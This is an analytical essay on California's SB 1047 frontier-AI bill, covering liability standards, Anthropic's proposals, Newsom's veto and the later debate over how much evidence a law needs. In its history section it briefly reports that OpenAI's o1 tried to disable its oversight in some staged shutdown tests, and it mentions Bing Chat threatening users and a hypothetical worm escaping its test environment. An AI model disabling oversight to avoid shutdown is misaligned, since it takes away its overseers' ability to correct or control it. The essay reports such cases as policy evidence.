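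Supporters replied that companies and governments had deliberately made other dangerous technologies safe. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, dated August 7, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) wrote that aircraft and medicines had become reliable this way. Yoshua Bengio and Hinton had both won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor. Lawrence Lessig is a law professor at Harvard, and Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley. The four called SB 1047 the "bare minimum" for effective regulation.

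The comparison supports their case for regulation more than their case on safeguards. A drug regulator can demand evidence because researchers know how to run a clinical trial, and the letter does not identify an equivalent for testing a model's safeguards. The comparison does undermine the idea that safety research will mature on its own while lawmakers wait. A week later in *Fortune*, Bengio (2024) also argued against that idea, saying the bill would give companies an incentive to invest in safety research. On this view, the methods were immature partly because no law had required anyone to develop them.

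### Whether early rules would lock in bad practice

Anthropic worried mainly that the state would require the wrong things. It described safety plans as "wet clay" and warned that a prescriptive law could lock the industry into poor practices for years. It also thought that regulators might be mistaken about which measures prevent a catastrophe, so that companies would spend time and money on compliance that did little for safety. This argument holds even if some tests were useful, as long as the best methods of 2024 would soon look poor. That assumption was plausible in a field where the score on a security test could go from nearly zero to perfect within two months once researchers gave models better tools.

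Wiener wrote in reply that the bill referred to NIST standards and industry best practice so that its requirements could change with the field, and that legislators would never pass anything if they waited for completely clear standards. Gandhi agreed that the science was still evolving but wrote that waiting for perfect information "simply does not hold water".

The point about flexibility is partly right. The bill left each developer to write its own plan and choose its own tests, so a company could replace a test that turned out to be poor. The bill was less flexible about the form of the plan, which had to describe the testing in enough detail for outsiders to repeat it. Anthropic objected that a developer could not fully describe every test before a training run lasting several months. The point about endless delay is a fair reply to Lofgren, who had asked for more study without saying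 how much, but not to Anthropic, which proposed a law that could take effect at once.

### Anthropic's deterrence proposal

Anthropic wanted the state to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes rather than judge their safety plans in advance. Under its proposal, every company developing a model that cost more than $100 million to train would have to write and publish a safety plan, but the state would not prescribe its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state could act if a company failed to write, publish or follow its plan or made materially false statements about it. It could also act against an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. If the plan fell short of best practices in a way that contributed materially to the catastrophe, the developer would share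 liability even if someone else had misused the model.

The company also wanted to abolish the Frontier Model Division, limit the whistleblower protections mainly to false statements and breaches of a company's own plan, and extend the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days. It promised to support the bill only if the legislature adopted every amendment.

The proposal makes good use of the difference between predicting a harm and explaining one. Before release, a developer must work out whether any of millions of users could turn the model into a weapon. After a disaster, investigators know what happened and can examine whether a particular weakness contributed. A court still needs a standard of good practice, but it can compare the developer with its competitors instead of deciding in the abstract how much testing would have been enough.

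But deterrence is weakest for the largest disasters. A company worth $20 billion that causes $200 billion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it, so liability for the rest gives it no further reason to be careful. Legislators could have required insurance to cover some of the gap, but Anthropic did not suggest this. Anthropic also presented it as an advantage that skeptics could choose not to guard against risks they did not believe in, "at their own peril", although the public would share that peril without having made the choice.

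In their letter defending SB 1047, Bengio and colleagues wrote that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for mitigating them. That argument fits Anthropic's proposal better than it fits the bill. Under a law that imposes liability only after a catastrophe, a company that correctly believes the risk is imaginary would pay almost nothing. Under SB 1047, it would still have had to run tests and write a detailed plan, and the attorney general could have sued over their quality.

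### Whether vague standards gave officials too much power

Even if nobody knows how much testing is enough, someone has to decide whether a company did enough. *California's proposed AI safety law puts developers at risk*, an essay on the website of DeepLearning.AI, the education company that Ng founded, describes a hypothetical developer that releases a model after taking what it sincerely believes are reasonable precautions. A few years later, an aggressive prosecutor persuades a jury that, in hindsight, those precautions were unreasonable. Anthropic worried more that the Frontier Model Division, with a broad, vague mandate in a field without established practices, might act on its "opinions or political agenda".

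Some complaints about discretion had nothing to do with safety science. Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, objected that from 2027 the division would have broad latitude to decide which models the law covered. It wanted the law to clearly require the division to update the criteria regularly, because it expected startups and universities to pass the computing threshold soon. NetChoice used the phrase "regulatory whim" in its letter to refer to uncertainty about the average price of cloud computing, which was part of the test for a covered model. Legislators could have fixed both problems through better drafting, without any new method for measuring danger.

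Supporters thought the fear of officials was overblown. Bengio and colleagues pointed out that the bill created no licenses, did not require government permission to train or release a model, and relied on companies' own risk assessments. Courts also require other businesses to act reasonably, including ones with little settled practice, though they usually judge this after an injury, when they have more evidence of what the company's choices led to.

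Although the reliance on self-assessment answers one worry, it creates another, because weak tests leave more room for judgment and under this bill a company with money at stake would have been the first to exercise it. In June, the California State Assembly's committee analysis quoted current and former OpenAI employees who had warned that AI companies have financial incentives to avoid effective oversight.

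Opponents who complained of both lock-in and vagueness wanted two things that are hard to combine. A legislature can make a duty more precise by naming tests and pass marks, but that writes current practice into law. If it leaves the content open, officials and juries have more to decide. Anthropic's plan avoided this choice for the period before a catastrophe by giving the state no say over the content of safety plans. After a catastrophe, a court would still have had to decide what "best practices" had been, so the developer in the DeepLearning.AI essay would have had much the same reason to fear a jury.

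### Who should bear the burden of proof

If premise 4 is true and no developer can show that its next model is acceptably safe, it seems at least as natural to conclude that developers should hold back the model as to conclude, as the objectors did, that California should delay the law.

None of the supporters made this reply so plainly in these exchanges. Gandhi came closest, arguing that models' unexpected behavior and growing power were the very reasons to pass the bill. The reply is clearest in the bill itself, which from the start placed more duties on a developer that could not rule out danger. By July, it banned public or commercial use of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Premise 3 leaves out the option of withholding a model, which a developer can do even without a trustworthy test or a proven safeguard. Withholding a model prevents most misuse by the public, although thieves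 might still steal it.

Opponents answered that this kind of product could not meet the standard. The coalition that wrote to legislators in June argued that it made no sense to demand a guarantee against misuse of a general-purpose technology. NetChoice and its allies wanted the law to punish the people who misuse AI. Anthropic also objected to the bill but rejected the comparison with ordinary tools. It agreed that courts should not blame a laptop maker for a terrorist's plans, which the maker cannot realistically prevent, but argued that developers can in principle train AI systems to refuse to help. That difference is real, but how much it justifies depends on how well the training works, which was also in doubt.

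A second answer was that holding models back also does harm. Lofgren feared that developers would stop releasing open models, on which smaller companies relied. She cited a federal report from July that had advised the government to monitor such models but not to restrict them for now. The AI researcher Kenneth Stanley, quoted by Context Fund, suggested that people should not use models for purposes for which nobody has validated them, but that the law should not punish the researcher who made the model. This would move the burden of proof to the user. It would work for a hospital choosing diagnostic software, but not for someone who wants a weapon and does not care whether the model has been validated.

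Uncertainty alone cannot settle which side is right. If a disaster would cause $500 billion of damage, and the available tests can only place the chance that a model enables it between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, the expected damage is anywhere from $5 million to $5 billion. If releasing the model would bring $1 billion in benefits, the low estimate favors release and the high estimate favors waiting. Aryeh Englander, a reader commenting on the essay about extinction probabilities at AI Snake Oil, wrote that uncertainty "cuts both ways", because people who distrust the forecasts cannot be confident either that restrictions are unnecessary or that they are right.

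A legislature therefore needs another reason to place the burden on one side. Supporters could point out that the developer knows most about its model and profits from it, while other people would suffer most of the damage, which might be irreversible. The harm from waiting was also limited at first. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, told TIME in June that the bill would not have covered any existing system, so it would not have taken any product off the market. These are good reasons for caution when specific evidence suggests a model might be dangerous, but they are weaker when the only ground for suspicion is that nobody has proved the model safe, because that is true of every new model.

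The burden-of-proof reply was also hard to reconcile with Wiener's own claims that his bill would demand little of companies. He told Fortune that SB 1047 was a "light touch, basic safety bill", and wrote to Lofgren that companies could meet it by doing what they had already promised. He needed the reply only if the tests were not good enough for that, and in that case the bill could have stopped a company from releasing its next model.

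## August and September 2024: reasonable care and the veto

On August 15, 2024, Wiener amended SB 1047 to meet many of these objections. Developers would now have to take reasonable care, the ordinary standard of negligence law, to prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The earlier version had required them to give reasonable assurance against such a risk. The Assembly passed the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), on August 28, and the Senate passed it the next day.

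### What the amendments changed

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, co-sponsored the bill. Its senior policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the standard had changed because models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm.

To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its safety plan, how faithfully it had followed the plan, how the plan compared with other developers' plans for similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risk. The bill described these considerations as "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer could lose even if its plan was as good as its competitors'.

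The amendments also postponed the detailed account of testing until the model existed. A developer now had to describe only a testing procedure before training, and then record the specific tests and results before release in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

Amendments removed the Frontier Model Division from the bill and gave its main tasks to the state's existing Government Operations Agency, which would update the computing threshold, issue safety guidance and write binding rules for auditors. They also expanded the board overseeing this work from five members to nine, adding seats for specialists in weapons, AI safety and the security of critical infrastructure.

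The state's power to act before harm occurred became much narrower. The attorney general could now seek a fine from a developer for unsafe practices only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could still ask a court for an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, before any damage, but the bar was high. Calvin noted that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. Brookings wrote that the change greatly weakened the bill and that the state could sue only once a critical harm had occurred or was imminent. The second claim is a slight overstatement, because an injunction was available earlier and the damage that justified a fine did not have to amount to a critical harm.

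The bill still required developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2026, to assess whether they were meeting their safety duties, and to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

One provision did not fit the new standard, because it depended on how dangerous a model was rather than how careful its developer had been. A developer still could not release a model, or use it in-house for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, "if there is an unreasonable risk" of critical harm. On a literal reading, a company that ran every sensible test but drew the wrong conclusion would have broken the law. The new limits on fines made that less alarming, and a court might have interpreted the provision in light of the rest of the bill, but developers would still have had to judge the size of the risk.

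Brookings expected the new standard to make safety efforts less rigorous but to increase legal certainty, since reasonable care has hundreds of years of precedent. But on August 23, CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, and its allies called the bill vague, citing as an example its demand for reasonable care against speculative weapons risks. Lofgren and Eshoo acknowledged that the bill had become clearer and more flexible, but still saw "substantial problems" in its basic design.

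### How courts judge care when no method is settled

In a negligence case, a jury usually decides whether the defendant took reasonable care. Juries and judges did this long before industries had technical standards. In the English case of Vaughan v. Menlove (1837), a man kept a haystack that he thought was safe, though his neighbors repeatedly warned him it could catch fire. It did, the fire damaged nearby buildings, and he had to pay. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) points out that no formal standard for managing hay existed, but the court could compare his conduct with common practice.

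Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive. In the T.J. Hooper case of 1932, tugboats without radio receivers missed weather reports that would have warned them of a storm. Although only some tugboat crews carried radios at the time, Judge Learned Hand held the owners negligent, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution. An AI developer therefore could not defend itself merely by showing that its competitors skipped the same test.

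Following a published standard would not guarantee safety from a lawsuit either. Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported court decisions about technology and found that judges almost never treat compliance with a standard as conclusive, and rarely treat noncompliance alone as proof of fault. They place AI in a "pre-standard phase", with no uniform measures of performance, where courts have to rely on analogies, expert witnesses and their own sense of what is reasonable.

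An injured person may have plenty of documents but struggle to find an expert witness willing to explain them to a jury. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan observes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that former employees of the leading developers founded and largely staff many of the independent groups that test frontier models. These experts may still own shares in their old employers, and their groups need the companies' cooperation to access models.

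Litigation can help an immature method become standard. When Wilhelm Röntgen demonstrated medical X-rays in 1895, most doctors regarded them as an interesting toy. According to Hurwitz and Lu, American courts began to admit X-ray images as evidence in 1897, and surgeons were soon advised to use them in difficult cases, if only to protect themselves.

### A $2 million safeguard

Courts may also weigh the cost of a precaution against the risk it would reduce. Hand expressed this as a formula in United States v. Carroll Towing Co. (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose from a pier. A defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution is smaller than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Most safeguards make harm less likely without ruling it out, so the probability that matters is the reduction the safeguard achieves:

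cost of the safeguard < reduction in probability × size of the harm

Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and the harm is $500 million of damage, the lowest figure in SB 1047's definition of critical harm. The cost is 0.4% of the damage, so the safeguard passes the test only if it lowers the probability of the harm by more than 0.4 percentage points, or one chance in 250.

To estimate that reduction, a developer has to know how likely the harm is without the safeguard and what share of the risk the safeguard removes. If the harm has a 1% chance and the safeguard halves it, the expected saving is $2.5 million and the developer should pay for the safeguard. If the chance is only 0.1%, even a perfect safeguard has an expected saving of $500,000 and fails the test.

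In 2024 nobody could put a reliable number on either quantity. The uplift studies had measured answers and plans, and the jailbreak tests had shown that safeguards could fail, but neither gave the probability of an attack. If experts could agree only that the safeguard lowered that probability by somewhere between 0.01 and 2 percentage points, it would be worth between $50,000 and $10 million. The company would be wasting its money on the safeguard if the low figure were right, and negligent to go without it if the high one were.

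Uncertainty on that scale doesn't always change the result. Against a harm of $50 billion, the same safeguard has to lower the probability by only 0.004 percentage points, so it passes even on the most pessimistic estimate of how much it helps. A delay that cost the developer $600 million could never pass against a $500 million harm, because it would cost more than the harm itself. The missing figure matters only in cases between these extremes. The cost is also uncertain, since a filter that blocks harmless requests burdens its users as well as its developer.

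When the figure is unknown, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Under the July text, the developer had to provide the assurance, so doubt counted against it. In a negligence suit, as Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, the injured person has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. A developer could point to the range from $50,000 to $10 million and argue that nobody had shown the safeguard was worth buying. With the move to reasonable care, immature science therefore became less of a risk to developers and more of an obstacle to anyone suing them. The bill partly offset this by making the rigor of the developer's own investigation relevant, so a company could be careless simply for making no effort to narrow the range.

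### The duty that already existed

Supporters of the new standard could reply that AI developers already had a duty of reasonable care, and that courts had never required figures of this kind before applying it. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), published three months before the amendments, explains that by default everyone owes this duty to the people whom their activities foreseeably put at risk of injury or property damage. In one of the paper's examples, a company's researchers test a model's abilities by prompting it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines, and the company may be liable for failing to contain it.

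The Hyperdimensional newsletter essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes tort liability, which includes negligence, as "an ambient legal phenomenon" from which no statute protects software. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that courts adapted tort law to harms in cyberspace without replacing it, and that they can do the same for AI.

This is a good answer to the claim that developers could not comply with such a standard. Courts applied reasonable care to early railroads and automobiles, when safety methods were also immature. A jury also does not have to determine how much a precaution would have reduced the probability of harm. It can consider whether the company ignored warnings, skipped a cheap test that its competitors ran, or released a model after its own staff had found a serious problem.

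The answer applies less to the parts of the bill that operate before any harm occurs. Negligence requires an injury; in Choi's example, a driver who runs a red light without hurting anyone may receive a citation but will not be found negligent. Under SB 1047, an auditor would have had to judge a developer's care every year, and a court might have had to judge it when the attorney general asked for an injunction. Neither would have known how events turned out, so both would have needed an agreed benchmark more than a jury does after an accident.

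Legal scholars disagree about whether reasonable care is the right standard for this field. Choi thinks it works well where people share norms and less well where expert opinion is deeply divided. Software engineers have long tried to define reasonable development practices, with little success. In its general framework for managing AI risk, NIST acknowledges a lack of consensus on "robust and verifiable measurement methods". Choi is somewhat optimistic because few companies build advanced models and they use similar techniques, but considers "customary care" arguably a better fit.

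Doctors and lawyers are held to a standard of customary care, which they meet by following an established practice, even one that only a minority of the profession accepts. Under this standard, AI developers could try different safety methods without a jury choosing between them, and courts could still punish obviously unacceptable conduct. But a handful of companies could all adopt the same weak practice, a danger that Hand's tugboat ruling guards against. SB 1047 took a middle course by making other developers' plans relevant but not decisive.

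Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, and would apply the strict liability that the law imposes on those activities. The person responsible would pay for any injury, however careful they were. A court would not need to know how much testing would have been enough, so immature methods would be no excuse. Early aviation, as Hurwitz and Lu note, was also subject to strict liability, so there is some precedent for treating a poorly understood technology this way.

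Choi objects that strict liability encourages companies to use what they know about preventing harm, but merely penalizes them if they don't know how to prevent it at reasonable cost. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because it takes account of a model's benefits to other people. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to steal cryptocurrency, and argues that the developer should not have to pay simply because the model taught well.

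But Ramakrishnan thinks that liability can also make the science worse. A developer that investigates a danger may create evidence for a future plaintiff, so it has a reason not to look. A company that expects a ruinous judgment may take greater risks to try to earn enough to survive. He concludes that the law must require companies to investigate and reduce risks before harm occurs, and to have independent parties check their work. SB 1047's testing and audit requirements would have done some of this. They were also among the provisions most open to the objection that the science was immature, so removing them would have made the bill easier to comply with but weakened the pressure to improve the methods.

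Nobody had measured how well any of these rules would prevent a catastrophe. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (March 2026), Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar still called the effectiveness of such measures uncertain, and surveyed 24 experts to identify the most promising ones.

### Anthropic's letter of August 21

After the amendments, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom in a letter signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. It considered the new text about halfway between the original bill and the version it had proposed in July, and thought companies like itself could manage the compliance burden.

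Anthropic still thought the science of AI safety was immature. It now concluded from this both that legislators should not write detailed rules too early and that they should push companies to invest in safety science instead of only making their models more powerful. The company thought the bill would encourage this investment by requiring safety plans and making their quality relevant to liability.

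Bengio had made a similar point about incentives a week earlier. It is somewhat more persuasive coming from Anthropic, which would have had to bear the cost, although Anthropic had already written a safety plan and so had less to lose than competitors without one. But if the law mainly exposes developers to lawsuits over the dangers they find, the incentive Ramakrishnan describes is reversed.

Anthropic's remaining worries were mostly about oversight before any harm occurred. Auditors would have to assess compliance with duties that included reasonable care, under binding rules written by a state agency. Anthropic thought this might produce well-defined standards if the state did it well, but audits that missed the most important safety questions if it did not. The company also worried that the attorney general might overreach in using the power to seek injunctions.

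Anthropic wrote in the letter that detailed, prescriptive rules like those for aircraft and cars might make sense in as little as two to three years, or from August 2026, once best practices were better established. It also expected that serious misuse of AI in areas such as biology and cybersecurity might be possible in as little as one to three years, or from August 2025. By these estimates, serious misuse could become possible a year before best practices were established well enough to write detailed rules.

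Anthropic wanted adaptable regulation to fill the gap. Like its July proposal, the rules would let companies decide what their safety plans contained. Anthropic wrote that requiring companies to publish their plans would not be enough by itself, because a developer could announce very weak practices and face only public disapproval.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) objected to how the bill selected models and to the evidence behind it.

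The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Newsom thought this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, without considering whether the system was used in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

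This objection has little to do with whether safety science is mature, because a legislator with perfect safety tests could still believe that the bill covered the wrong models. Newsom's criticism of the thresholds also had some merit. From 2027, the Government Operations Agency could have changed the amount of computing power that brought a newly trained model under the law, but not the requirement that this computing power cost more than $100 million. A cheap, specialized model would therefore have stayed outside the law, however dangerous it proved to be.

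Separately, Newsom appealed to science. He accepted that California might have to act without Congress, but wrote that its approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He would not settle for a law that lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and he cited the US AI Safety Institute's work on guidance against "demonstrable risks" as a better example.

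Newsom's objection was mostly about a different gap in knowledge from Lofgren's. Lofgren had doubted that developers had reliable ways to test for critical harms, while Newsom wanted better evidence about where AI capabilities were heading and which risks were real. He did not mention the reasonable-care standard or claim that companies would be unable to meet it. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences, but he did not specify what evidence would justify them.

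The two objections are also hard to satisfy together. To regulate models by their "actual risks" instead of their size, as Newsom suggested, the state would need to measure how dangerous each model is, and critics of the bill had argued all summer that nobody could do this reliably. Anyone who shares their doubts has a reason to keep a size threshold, which is crude but measurable.

Lofgren welcomed the veto in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), repeating that any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data" and adding that Congress should handle the issue. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, replied in *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047* (2024) that the bill would only have held the largest companies to the basic safety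 testing they had already promised. Newsom committed to finding another approach with the legislature and outside specialists, and convened a group of experts to advise him.

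## October 2024 to June 2025: how much evidence a law needs

After the veto, the argument over SB 1047 broadened into one about how much evidence lawmakers need before they regulate a fast-moving technology. In June 2025, the experts Newsom had convened recommended rules meant mainly to produce the evidence that lawmakers lack.

### The evidence dilemma

In the January 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, 96 experts led by Yoshua Bengio described lawmakers' choice of when to act as an "evidence dilemma" (Bengio, 2025). If lawmakers act early, on limited evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, they may leave society unprepared, or find that it is too late to reduce the risk, for instance because models' abilities have suddenly improved.

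The experts experienced this themselves on a small scale. They finished writing on December 5, 2024, and before the report came out, OpenAI announced test results for o3, which far outperformed earlier models at programming and at abstract and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a note saying that until recently he had thought one of these results was out of reach. There was still no public information about what o3 could do in practice, so lawmakers did not know how much danger it added.

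The dilemma was less acute for harms that were already well documented, such as scams, privacy violations and AI-made child sexual abuse material. Evidence was only beginning to emerge for AI-assisted hacking, biological attacks and loss of control over AI systems. Some experts thought these risks were decades away, while others thought AI could harm whole societies within a few years. SB 1047 had dealt almost entirely with disputed risks like these.

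Companies and governments had begun to write plans that might ease the dilemma. Some plans require a specific safeguard once there is new evidence of a risk, and others require the developer to provide evidence of safety before it releases a model. When tests are too weak to show whether a model is safe, the developer can go ahead under the first kind of plan but not under the second.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues described the risk of acting early as "entrenching ineffective interventions", which is similar to Anthropic's 2024 worry about locking in poor practice. The choice between acting early and waiting is less stark if lawmakers can also pass rules that generate evidence. Much of the debate in these months was about which rules do that and whether to adopt them immediately.

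### A high standard for "highly committal" policy

Five days before the veto, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) proposed that evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" if lawmakers pursue "highly committal" policy. The 17 researchers who wrote it feared that a major law might do more harm than good if its drafters did not clearly understand the risks. One of them, Fei-Fei Li, had criticized SB 1047 that summer.

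They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger that an AI model adds beyond that of existing technology such as search engines. They also supported transparency requirements for advanced models and suggested that a registry of these models might help. To give early warning of danger, they wanted laboratory testing by developers and a system for reporting misuse after release.

Their most useful idea was a blueprint that would match possible findings with policy responses in advance. Lawmakers might agree, for example, that if a controlled trial shows that a model doubles novices' success at a dangerous laboratory task, its developer must restrict access to it. They could agree on this even if they disagreed about whether a trial would ever show such a result. Lofgren's letters did not say what evidence would justify a law, and a blueprint like this would have done so.

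However, the researchers called for a blueprint but did not draft one. The blueprint was the last of four milestones, after a classification of risks, studies of marginal risk and a classification of possible policies. They did not define "highly committal" or say what evidence would meet the standard. A licensing system presumably counts as highly committal and a duty to publish a safety plan presumably does not, but a reader could classify SB 1047 either way.

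### The case against waiting for evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (February 2025) that setting the standard of evidence too high can make the evidence harder to get. They argued that the existing evidence is a biased sample, partly because companies choose what to publish. After users found in February 2023 that Bing Chat sometimes threatened them, for example, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also tend to study what they can easily measure, such as openly prejudiced statements by a model, and to neglect subtler biases.

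A disaster that has never happened leaves no data. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after nine successful launches had made engineers complacent about safety warnings. By the same calculation used for safeguard tests, nine successes in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 28%.

They also argued that industries have often used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, in disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They printed three quotations without attribution and invited readers to guess the sources. One came from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another from a 1990 paper against climate action, and the third from a letter about SB 1047 by Lofgren and other members of Congress.

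The exercise is clever but proves less than it seems to. An honest skeptic and a dishonest lobbyist can ask for more evidence in the same words, and the historical examples all come from disputes in which the danger turned out to be real. Tobacco companies hid evidence that existed, but in 2024 much of the evidence about catastrophic risks from AI did not exist. Still, the history gives lawmakers a reason not to treat a lack of public evidence as a sign of safety when an industry controls much of the research.

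Casper and colleagues added that five of the 17 researchers, including Li, had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. In October 2024 the researchers acknowledged on their website that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not name the companies. These ties don't make the argument wrong, but a lawmaker might well have wanted to know about them.

The most important part of the reply is its distinction between "substantive" rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, and "process" rules, which govern how they do it. For example, a ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak science can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. They draw the opposite conclusion about process rules, because these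 help fill the gaps in the science.

They listed 15 policies of this kind, including registration of models, internal and independent risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had nine of them fully in place and five partly in place. The United States had one, a government AI safety institute, and incomplete proposals for two more.

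SB 1047 contained both kinds of rule. Its requirements to write a safety plan and hire an auditor were mainly about process, while its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk was substantive. Someone who accepts the distinction could therefore have supported passing much of the bill and postponing the rest.

Casper and colleagues also explain why companies may not produce this evidence voluntarily. Like Ramakrishnan, they worry that a company's records can be used against it in court, and they note that lawyers commonly warn companies against writing down the dangers of their products. If the law requires every developer to keep records, none can gain an advantage by staying ignorant, and courts can compare companies' records.

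The two groups agreed on more than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues had endorsed transparency requirements, and Casper and colleagues conceded that immature science can justify delaying limits on models. They disagreed mainly about timing. Bommasani's group wanted more study of which companies to cover and what they should disclose. Casper's group thought mistakes on these points would do little harm, since at worst some companies would do unnecessary paperwork.

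### The California Report

Newsom had asked Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to lead his expert group. Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institution, and Chayes was dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. The three released a draft on March 18, 2025, received more than 60 submissions on it, and published the final text on June 17 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

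Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer led the writing of the report, and five of the 17 researchers behind the 2024 proposal worked on it. The draft's reviewers included Bengio and Lessig, who had campaigned for SB 1047, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist skeptical of forecasts of extreme risk.

The working group took no position on any bill. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of evidence people submit to US federal agencies, distinguishes "issue advocates", who cite evidence to narrow the choice of policies, from "honest brokers", who cite it to widen the choice. The California group was clearly trying to be an honest broker, although its recommendations favored some kinds of rules over others.

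The group agreed that the science was immature, and described current evaluations as "nascent and ad hoc". But it saw this as a reason for lawmakers to accept more kinds of evidence. Evidence-based policy in medicine, where the science is stronger, often relies on randomized trials. For AI, the group also accepted historical comparisons, simulations, modeling and attempts to make systems fail as evidence. It gave the example that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great damage without seeing one explode.

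This was a considerable change of emphasis from the "high evidentiary standard" of 2024. The nuclear example is of limited help, because physicists can base that prediction on a well-tested theory, and nobody has a comparable theory of what a more capable AI model will do. The group also could not give Newsom a clear version of the "empirical trajectory analysis" he had asked for in his veto message. It reported that experts disagreed about whether capabilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, with partial evidence for each view.

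The main recommendations changed little between March and June. Pasadena Now's *Newsom's New AI Report Could Shape Legislation* (2025) notes that the final text, like the draft, stressed whistleblower protection and independent audits. According to its list of revisions, the group added a discussion of models that companies use internally, suggested protecting whistleblowers who are not employees, and sharpened its criticism of thresholds based only on computing power. It also put more emphasis on defining reportable incidents narrowly at first, so that important reports would not be lost among too many others.

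The most significant addition was a passage saying that evidence of risks from weapons and loss of control had grown even since March. In April, OpenAI had reported that several of its biology evaluations indicated its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early-warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks. This evidence came from the companies' own evaluations, which the group did not consider rigorous, but such tests can still justify concern and further investigation.

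### What the group learned from history

The working group relied on historical cases partly because it had little direct evidence. Its longest case studies are on the internet, tobacco and fossil fuels.

Engineers designed the early internet for a small community of people who trusted each other, although researchers were already calling for better security in the 1970s. In 1988 a student, Robert Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It spread out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the underlying weaknesses remained as the internet became commercial. The group concluded that early design choices persist once the opportunity to improve them has passed. This is a good answer to Anthropic's warning about lock-in, because an industry without rules can also become locked into poor practice.

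Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, and tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but in public the companies emphasized uncertainty. The first federal regulation, in 1966, required only a brief warning on cigarette packs, and weak federal rules overrode stronger efforts by states. A 1998 settlement required the companies to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. The group concluded that companies should have to disclose what they know about risks, and that outsiders must be able to check it, since the tobacco industry had distorted even the public evidence.

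The fossil fuel case is about prediction. In 1968 a report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and possible melting of the ice caps. ExxonMobil's researchers later modeled global warming with 63–83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative. The group inferred that simulations can justify action before anyone observes the harm, and that independent experts should assess a company's claims. It cited an AI parallel from tests in which OpenAI's o1 tried to disable its oversight 5% of the time when led to believe it would be shut down. The parallel is loose because climate scientists can compare their models with measured temperatures, whereas the rate in a staged test does not measure how often a model would behave that way in normal use.

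Three shorter cases show regulation working well:

- Pesticide regulators require toxicity studies and reassess products as knowledge improves, but they can grant conditional registrations and emergency exemptions. The group's lesson was to combine penalties with practical support.
- California's building code sets precise limits, such as a maximum stair height of 7.5 inches. Officials arrived at the rules through trial and error, and builders still put up houses every day. The group took this as evidence for clear standards.
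- Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the federal government required belts in new cars from 1968. They have since saved more than 8,900 lives a year without making cars less useful, which the group cited against the idea that safety and innovation must conflict.

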